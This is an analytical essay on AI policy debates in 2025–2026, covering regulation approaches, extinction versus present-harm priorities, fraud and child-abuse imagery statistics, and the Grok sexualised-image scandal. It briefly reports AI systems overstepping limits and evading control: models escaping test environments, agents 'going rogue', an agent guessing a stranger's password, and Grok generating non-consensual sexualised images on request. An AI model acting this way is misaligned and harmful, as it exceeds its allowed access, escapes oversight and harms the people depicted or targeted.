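Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, prefers rules about uses because he thinks there is no "one" AI, only tools with different applications in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. A medical regulator already knows how to recognize a dangerous diagnosis, which a new AI agency would have to learn. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* sets out the opposing view that developers can prevent some harmful outputs most efficiently while building a model. Critics answer that constraints on models obstruct useful products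 and prevent little harm. The paper calls many of these criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the dispute.

Whether to regulate the uses of AI or its developers depends on who can prevent the harm. An employer can check whether its hiring software treats applicants fairly, so a rule about uses makes sense there. A criminal who downloads a model will ignore rules about uses, so the developer can prevent that harm only before release, if at all. Agents probably need both kinds of rule, because their behaviour depends on the developer's training and on the access the user gives them.

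### The harder line against special rules

Some writers go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. The law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that a ban on dangerous AI research would be nearly impossible to enforce and would give a military advantage to countries that ignored it. He wanted governments to fund research on safe AI instead. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that most innovations do far more good than harm, so governments should encourage AI by default and deal with specific problems through targeted rules as they arise.

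The US administration has taken a similar line, though not consistently. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). That December, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described the order as hitting California hardest. States continued to pass such laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

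In June 2026, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw this as a sharp change, although the arrangement was voluntary.

In September, several AI executives called for a slowdown or for stronger safety measures. Vance told reporters on 14 September that he found it odd for AI companies to be "begging the government to regulate them", and *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him calling it "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) notes that he didn't explain what he thought the companies would gain. Large companies might gain an advantage over smaller rivals that couldn't afford the cost of compliance. Vance had made a similar complaint in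 Paris about European privacy law, according to *Vance outlines open forward looking AI agenda* (The Daily Signal, 2025). This suspicion is a good reason to look closely at how a rule affects small companies.

Vance gave a fuller account of his position on 29 September, after technology executives met Trump at the White House. He dismissed the idea of an AI like Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he thought careless developers could build products that hurt people, and he called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of the most advanced models. His remedies were better cyber defence, competition between companies and existing product liability law, which lets people sue over defective products. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). If that failed, the government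 could build on it, but it should not begin with "a massive new regulatory regime". He also accepted that careful regulation can make people safer.

At the same meeting, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open whether these steps might become law. Kapoor and Narayanan also support audits, so the remaining disagreement on this point is whether to make them compulsory.

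Lind, who opposes a comprehensive AI law, is also sceptical of self-regulation. He observes that it has succeeded mostly in industries that can do the public relatively little harm. A voluntary accord also does not bind a company that refuses to sign.

### Three separate claims

Opponents of special AI rules often combine the claims that the harms are small, that existing law already covers them, and that regulation does more harm than good. Each claim needs different evidence, though few prominent opponents rely on all three.

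Hardly anyone in this debate makes the first claim without qualification. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reported that Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, but that remark doesn't address smaller harms. Vance concedes that hacking is a danger, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI poses misuse risks.

A more careful version of the claim is that AI adds little to harms that people could already cause. This is the test of marginal risk, under which a harm counts against AI only so far as AI adds to what search engines, image editors or ordinary software allowed:

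marginal harm = harm with AI − harm that would have happened without it.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the test into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a threat, describes the risk and defences that existed before open models, and looks for evidence of the risk the models add. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed existing studies of misuse and found that most did not adequately show how much risk open models added.

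The test prevents a common error. If 1,000 people use an AI tool to fake an image, and 900 of them would otherwise have done it with an ordinary editor, only 100 of the fakes are due to AI. But the test is easy to misapply, because AI can make an old crime much cheaper without making any single attempt more convincing. The total loss from a fraud is

number of attempts × success rate × loss per victim.

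In an invented example, a scammer writes 100 personal letters a week by hand, and 2% of them succeed. With AI, he sends 10,000 a week, and 1% succeed. If each victim loses $5,000, his weekly takings rise from $10,000 to $500,000. Someone who compared only the success rate per letter would find the AI letters half as effective and might conclude that AI added no risk.

The choice of baseline also matters. If it includes last year's AI models, each new model may seem to add very little, even though several years of small additions can amount to a large one. Over-literal systems should be compared with the person or simpler software that would otherwise have done the job. A clerk told to shorten a waiting list might also remove patients unfairly, but probably wouldn't remove hundreds in one night.

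The marginal risk test shows whether AI needs special treatment, but the harm may deserve a law even when the marginal risk is low. If people could already make fake sexual images with an ordinary image editor, that is an argument for a law that covers both AI and image editors.

The second claim is that existing law is enough. Trump wrote on 19 September that the government could deal with "BAD" AI through the existing criminal and civil justice system. Lina Khan, a prominent critic of large technology companies who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, made a similar argument. She wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Lind takes the two to agree that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate. But Khan also wrote that governments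 should pursue new efforts alongside enforcement, so her statements are weak support for the case against new rules.

A law can also forbid a harm without doing much to prevent it. Fraud is illegal everywhere, but the police may never find a swindler who works from abroad. Lawsuits against AI companies help only if victims can show what caused their loss and the company can afford to pay.

The third claim has to hold for light rules as well as drastic ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence on nonproliferation counts only against the drastic ones. Vance's position is mostly about timing, since he would try liability and competition first and add rules if they failed. This approach is reasonable for harms that are frequent, modest and recoverable, because a government can learn from the early cases. It is much riskier for an attack that could kill thousands, because the first case may be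 the disaster the rule should have prevented. Competition may not help either if it makes companies hurry.

The administration also worries about falling behind China. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a country should measure its gains from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. By that measure, managing these risks helps a country compete.

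### Progress in 2026 and the forecast of slow change

The American economy in early 2026 looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. In their 2026 essay, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Thompson accepts their forecast for work but not their view of the risks. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products.

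AI systems have meanwhile become more capable very quickly. This makes the forecast less reassuring, though it doesn't directly refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor always distinguished what a model can do from how widely people use it. Models broke out of test environments in the summer, and by September companies were reporting "mounting examples" of agents going rogue, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. None of this required hospitals or factories to change how they work. AI companies can also use new models on their own computers long before most other businesses adopt them, so powerful agents may do real work inside those companies first.

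In the LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that the labour-market forecast is probably closer to right than wrong, but objects to the inference that AI is like past technologies because the change is gradual, since a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The blogger still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important to strengthen defences quickly.

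Slow adoption gives legislators time to write rules for hiring software and medical tools, but much less time to deal with hacking. If a dangerous capability becomes public within a few months of its first appearance, a hospital has only those months to find and fix its security weaknesses, and many hospitals will need longer. Kapoor and Narayanan's own reasoning therefore supports testing the most capable models before release and giving defenders early access to them.

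## The views that rank the harms: extinction first, or present harms first

Some people who want strong action on AI object to weighing its harms together. One group thinks extinction has to drive policy, because the rules that fraud or accidents would justify are too weak to stop a system that escapes human control. An opposing group thinks talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Either group could support a law against voice-cloning fraud, but they disagree about where governments should put most of their effort.

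### Extinction first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and that one built in the current race between companies would do so. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer for The Argument agrees with about half of what they say but thinks the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

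In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares answers people who would rather campaign on job loss or chatbot-assisted bioterrorism. He thinks listeners notice when speakers argue from concerns that the speakers privately consider secondary. He also thinks the tactic is unnecessary. At one dinner where guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, an elected official replied that he was more worried that someone might build self-improving AI within three years and that it might wipe out humanity.

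Soares's main objection is that the remedies differ. He concedes that there "isn't zero overlap", but he has watched acquaintances draw attention to the bioterrorism problem for years without getting any measure that would prevent superintelligence.

Ordinary rules such as liability and disclosure might fall short because they do nothing about a system that has copied itself onto computers its maker doesn't control. A rule strict enough to prevent such copying could cost far more than fraud losses would justify, so a government that counted only fraud would not adopt it.

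Barnett and Scher (2025), who also work at MIRI, describe what such a rule might involve in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor the most advanced AI work and stop it on demand. They expect this to lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

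Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies under limited oversight. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rate the danger of each as follows.

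| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Catastrophic misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The argument for putting extinction first is that a country could prevent misuse and still go extinct, as the ratings for the National Project illustrate. The risk of misuse is rated low because a government monopoly could keep powerful models away from terrorists. The risk of losing control is still rated high because the government would be racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

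These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be uncontrollable, would fill in the first column differently. Barnett and Scher admit that their own plan would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. They call Light-Touch "extremely unsafe". They are also pessimistic about relying on better defences, the approach Kapoor and Narayanan favour, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

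Michael Frank took a milder position in the 2023 CSIS paper. He wanted Congress to start with existential risk because both parties took it seriously, and because even a small chance of extinction deserves some attention. He noted that NASA was spending about $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. He also thought that starting with the gravest harms would prevent over-regulation. Putting extinction first can therefore be an argument for fewer rules as well as for a worldwide halt.

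### Present harms first

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is a reply in the magazine *Noema* to the 2023 extinction statement. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They accept that AI could kill millions of people, for instance if a flawed system controlled nuclear weapons, but they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have little reason to kill them before machines ran the whole economy, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then.

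Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) answer in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a superintelligence would probably be good at manipulating people and could find ways to get resources without their help. Once it existed, later chances to intervene might be of little use.

The *Noema* argument about priorities depends only on extinction being unlikely, not on that dispute. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study every danger, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Richards and colleagues also mention asteroids, but they stress how little the world spends on this known existential risk. Their point is compatible with Frank's, because a remote danger can deserve a modest budget without becoming a "global priority". Richards and colleagues do want some research on existential risk to continue.

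They also claim that giving priority to extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but that "the converse is not true." This is the weakest step in the essay. If attention is finite, time spent on biased hiring software is time taken from containing advanced models. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also helps prevent extinction, and Soares denies that it helps enough.

A Brookings commentary from July 2025 reached a similar ranking for a different reason. It recommended devoting most effort to urgent harms because AI progress seemed to have slowed and general intelligence seemed remote, though it accepted that developers would eventually have to deal with existential risk. AI has improved quickly since then, so the commentary's reasoning now supports giving existential risk more attention than it recommended.

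The criticism grew sharper after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) grants that existential risk deserves some attention but thinks fixating on it obscures problems AI already causes. He cites the bombing of an Iranian elementary school, which killed more than 100 children after the US military, in his account, relied too heavily on AI to choose targets. He also mentions a lawsuit's allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used an error-prone model to deny claims.

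Grossman says such harms often happen because people overrate AI. If he is right, talk of all-powerful machines could do damage even if it takes up no one's time, by encouraging officers and managers to trust systems that make mistakes.

Other critics question executives' motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Some executives may be trying to distract people from those harms, but they may not succeed.

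The business professor Ethan Mollick makes the same complaint without the suspicion. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he fears that focusing on it leaves no room to discuss jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

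### Whether extinction talk distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

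One group of participants was assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the three studies, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

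The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

One result did favour the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same kind of correction, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result. The difference there was 0.11 points in the other direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With or without the headlines, participants in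 the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of heavy coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not how legislators use their time or funders spend their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also notes that their result doesn't settle who sets the agenda in institutions or which problems regulators notice.

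Swoboda and colleagues examined those institutional questions by breaking the distraction argument into steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

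The argument's conclusion is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues call the argument that fear of extinction distracts from present harms "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives have dominated policy debates in other industries too, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

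Their paper is more convincing as a list of gaps in the argument than as proof that no distraction occurs. They rely on a handful of examples, and finding no evidence of an effect is weak evidence against it when few people have looked. They also wrote before the chief executives of several AI companies publicly warned of existential risk in September 2026, so their doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future now seems less justified. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

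### Small harms that add up

Some researchers reject the choice between present and existential harms because they think present harms can lead to existential ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture of existential catastrophe, a single abrupt, large-scale event, "decisive". In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

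She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fake media have made people distrust what they see, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into vital networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

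One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. This example shows that damage can spread, but not that it would be permanent, and humanity recovered. Her scenario is more convincing as a path to a very large catastrophe than to an existential one. She allows for this weaker reading, and it is enough to justify monitoring how harms combine.

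*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest argument that harms from existing AI can worsen other existential risks. Fake videos during a nuclear crisis, for example, might lead a government to misjudge an enemy's intentions.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two paths need different kinds of oversight. A government could provide both. For a decisive catastrophe, she suggests central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For accumulating harms, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

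### Measures that serve one aim or both

Testing, security and incident reporting are the most plausible ways to reduce both kinds of harm. Testers with early access to a model can check whether it would help a novice make a pathogen and whether it tries to get round limits on its own access. Good security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and remove its safeguards. Barnett and Scher include such security in their research plan for a halt. A halt would achieve little if others kept improving stolen copies.

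Incident reporting, for example, serves both aims. Suppose a law required companies to report every case of an agent using an account without permission. A report about the agent that guessed a stranger's password to get concert tickets could lead its maker to fix the fault before other people lost their tickets. If such reports became more common as models improved, regulators would also learn that agents were getting better at evading restrictions, which matters to anyone worried about losing control of them.

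The benefit for extinction risk depends on small failures coming before large ones. If a system could conceal its behaviour, its failures might go unreported until it was too late. Soares also thinks there may be little time left to learn from mistakes.

A rule that companies must label AI-generated images may help voters recognise fakes, but it does nothing to contain a system that has escaped human control. A halt on frontier development could reduce that risk, but criminals could still use the voice-cloning tools they already have.

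Richards and colleagues give limits on releasing open models as an example of a rule that makes sense for preventing a rogue AI but might hinder transparency and competition. Barnett and Scher expect openly released models to help terrorists, so in their view such limits would also prevent misuse. Whether a rule helps prevent both rogue AI and misuse therefore depends partly on how much AI helps attackers.

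### How legislatures and funders divide their effort

The available counts suggest that concern about extinction has not crowded out other subjects in American state legislatures. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports by 18 state AI committees. The committees discussed discrimination in 61% of the reports and fraud or manipulation in 44%. None discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals, a subject that appears in 48% of the research papers used for comparison. The committees also covered the benefits of AI in more depth than the risks, so enthusiasm for AI may compete for legislators' attention more than fear of extinction does.

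State legislators have also been able to work on both chatbots and frontier models. States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Chatbots were the most common subject, with close to 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen new laws, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Some states were also working on rules for frontier models.

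*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers speeches in 33 parliaments, provides a check on Mollick's worry about jobs. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, and the share of them connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that speeches connecting AI to work rose from about 0.2% of substantive debate to nearly 0.6%. That is still a small share, but it is roughly three times what it was in 2023, when the extinction statement appeared.

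It is harder to tell whether funding for extinction risk reduces funding for present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, a large sum for a cause whose central arguments the paper argues are weak. But this reduced funding for present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on them. Research seems less skewed toward extinction than funding does, since Kasirzadeh's earlier review of AI safety papers found very few that dealt explicitly with extinction.

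These counts don't show what legislatures and funders would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. The sudden alarm of September 2026 offers a better test, because most state committees and parliaments had set their agendas before it began. Researchers could count hearings, bills and enforcement staff devoted to fraud, discrimination and deepfakes before and after that month, and compare legislatures that took up extinction with those that didn't. They could also check whether individual foundations reduced their grants for present harms when they began to fund work on existential risk. A consistent fall would support the critics, while steady or rising effort would count against them.

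The extinction-first view should be tested differently, by checking whether agencies created to deal with smaller harms later gain the power to inspect frontier models and stop their development. If they do, regulating fraud and chatbots first may slowly lead to the controls Barnett and Scher want. If they never do, Soares will have been right that campaigning on lesser harms doesn't produce those controls.

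## The harm people already do with AI: fraud, sexual images and deception

People already use AI to steal money, make sexual images of others without their consent and mislead voters. These harms don't require a frontier model, and police forces and charities have begun to count them. Whether new rules are warranted depends on how large the harms are and how much of the harm would have happened anyway, which is the test of marginal risk. Some published figures are counts of reported cases. Others are extrapolations from a sample and can be far less certain than they look.

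### Fraud

A swindler gains from approaching a target only if

chance of success × loss per victim > cost per attempt.

Suppose a scam phone call costs $5 in labor and a successful one brings in $2,000 (invented figures). The calls are profitable only if more than one in 400 succeeds. If software can make each call for 5 cents, the scammer breaks even at one success in 40,000. Automation therefore makes it profitable to target people who would hardly ever fall for a scam, including in languages the scammer doesn't speak.

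Voice cloning and deepfake video mainly make fraud more likely to succeed, because people have long treated a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and transferred about $25 million. Criminals had impersonated executives by email for years. Here the email alone had failed, so the deepfakes probably persuaded the employee, though one case can't show how often that happens.

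A chatbot may also be better than a person at persuading strangers to give money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted by text with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The charity was genuine and the sums were tiny, so the study doesn't show that AI would triple a fraudster's income, but AI may make scams more convincing as well as more numerous.

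The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. Its report on 2025 was the first to cover AI separately. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 were AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

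The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes a given scam more lucrative, because most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, an expensive type of fraud. Those scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams overall cost victims $8.6 billion, so about 93% of that money was lost in cases with no known link to AI.

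The FBI classes complaints as AI-related if they "contained references to" AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The figure therefore depends on what victims noticed and reported. Someone who spent months messaging an investor may never learn that he was a chatbot. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI accepts that it may be too low.

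The $893 million figure reasonably describes losses in which criminals used AI, but not losses that AI caused. A complaint about a bogus company that promised to trade shares with AI mentions AI even if the thieves used only an ordinary website. Scammers also use AI to generate fake social media profiles, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), but a stolen photograph might have worked just as well. The amount victims lost because of AI could be several times higher than $893 million or well below it.

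Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26%, in 2025. Even if AI caused all of the $893 million, and no losses the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of that increase. Either victims don't notice most of the AI used in the scams against them, or most of the growth has other causes.

Many of the obvious remedies for fraud work whether or not the scam uses AI. In December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including ones in which AI-generated public figures claim to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements, which people in the EU saw billions of times. It suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are and exchange warnings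 with banks. Those measures would work equally well against a scam that used a hired actor, so fraud is a stronger argument for rules against fraud in general than for rules about AI.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has counted AI-generated material since 2023. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). These videos often include real children whom viewers could recognise (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026). They also tend to be more extreme, with 65% falling into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

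In its newest count, the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

The long-term trend is less steady than this comparison suggests. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the previous year. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. If IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by roughly a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. Still images then increased steeply in 2026. Counts can swing like this because offenders change their habits or because analysts happen to find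 a large collection.

These are confirmed finds, so they set only a minimum for how much material exists. AI is still a small part of the charity's work. The IWF handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025. Even if each of the 8,029 AI items had come from a separate report, fewer than 3% of reports would have involved AI.

Victims are recognisable in the videos, which counts against treating synthetic images as a harmless substitute for the abuse of real children. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that the technology is also revictimising survivors and overwhelming investigators.

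A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed the images were fake or altered, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news item published in October. The figure for all of 2025 was 397. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, and many children will have told nobody.

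### The Grok scandal

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article, gives one estimate of the number of images and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse.

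| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, posted 29 December–8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Total it was applied to | 4.4 million images | 4.6 million images |
| Estimate | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Both figures are extrapolations. The *Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help with its analysis. It found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With a random sample of 20,000, chance is unlikely to have moved the 65% by a full percentage point. The figure depends much more on CCDH's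 definition of "sexualised", which included anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions.

The estimate of 3 million sexualized Grok images also didn't account for whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. It is therefore an estimate of images rather than victims. It would include a holiday photo that a woman had edited to show herself in a new bikini, and if strangers had undressed the same woman in 50 images, it would count all 50.

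The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the estimate, because 23,000 is near the middle of the range and some of the images may not meet the legal definition. Even the bottom of the range is more than twice the number of AI images and videos that IWF confirmed in all of 2025, though the two organisations applied different definitions.

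AI's contribution is unusually easy to see here. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a fourteenfold increase. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Photo editors and "nudifying" websites had existed for years, so anyone determined to make such a picture already could. But now the tool was free, famous and built into a network where the victim's photograph and her acquaintances already were. On 8 January X restricted image-making to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply.

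Some of the abuse stopped in January, but Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private, where outsiders couldn't count them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and that the company blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it.

Most of the evidence of how this affects the people depicted is testimony. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote under a picture of herself, adding that she had given no permission. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes the harm to children through its analysts' accounts and offenders' conversations. These sources show that people suffer, but they don't measure how many become ill, leave school or lose work, which a cost-benefit analysis would need to know. The moral case depends less on those numbers, because making and publishing a sexual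 image of someone against her will wrongs her whether or not those harms follow, just as secretly filming her undressing would.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations within weeks. Ofcom, Britain's online services regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert (2026). Three weeks later it concluded that it had no power to investigate xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains that the law limited what Ofcom could do about images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could investigate only whether X had dealt with the risk of such images spreading on its network.

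In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had found that Grok kept generating sexualised images on request, even when users said the subject hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

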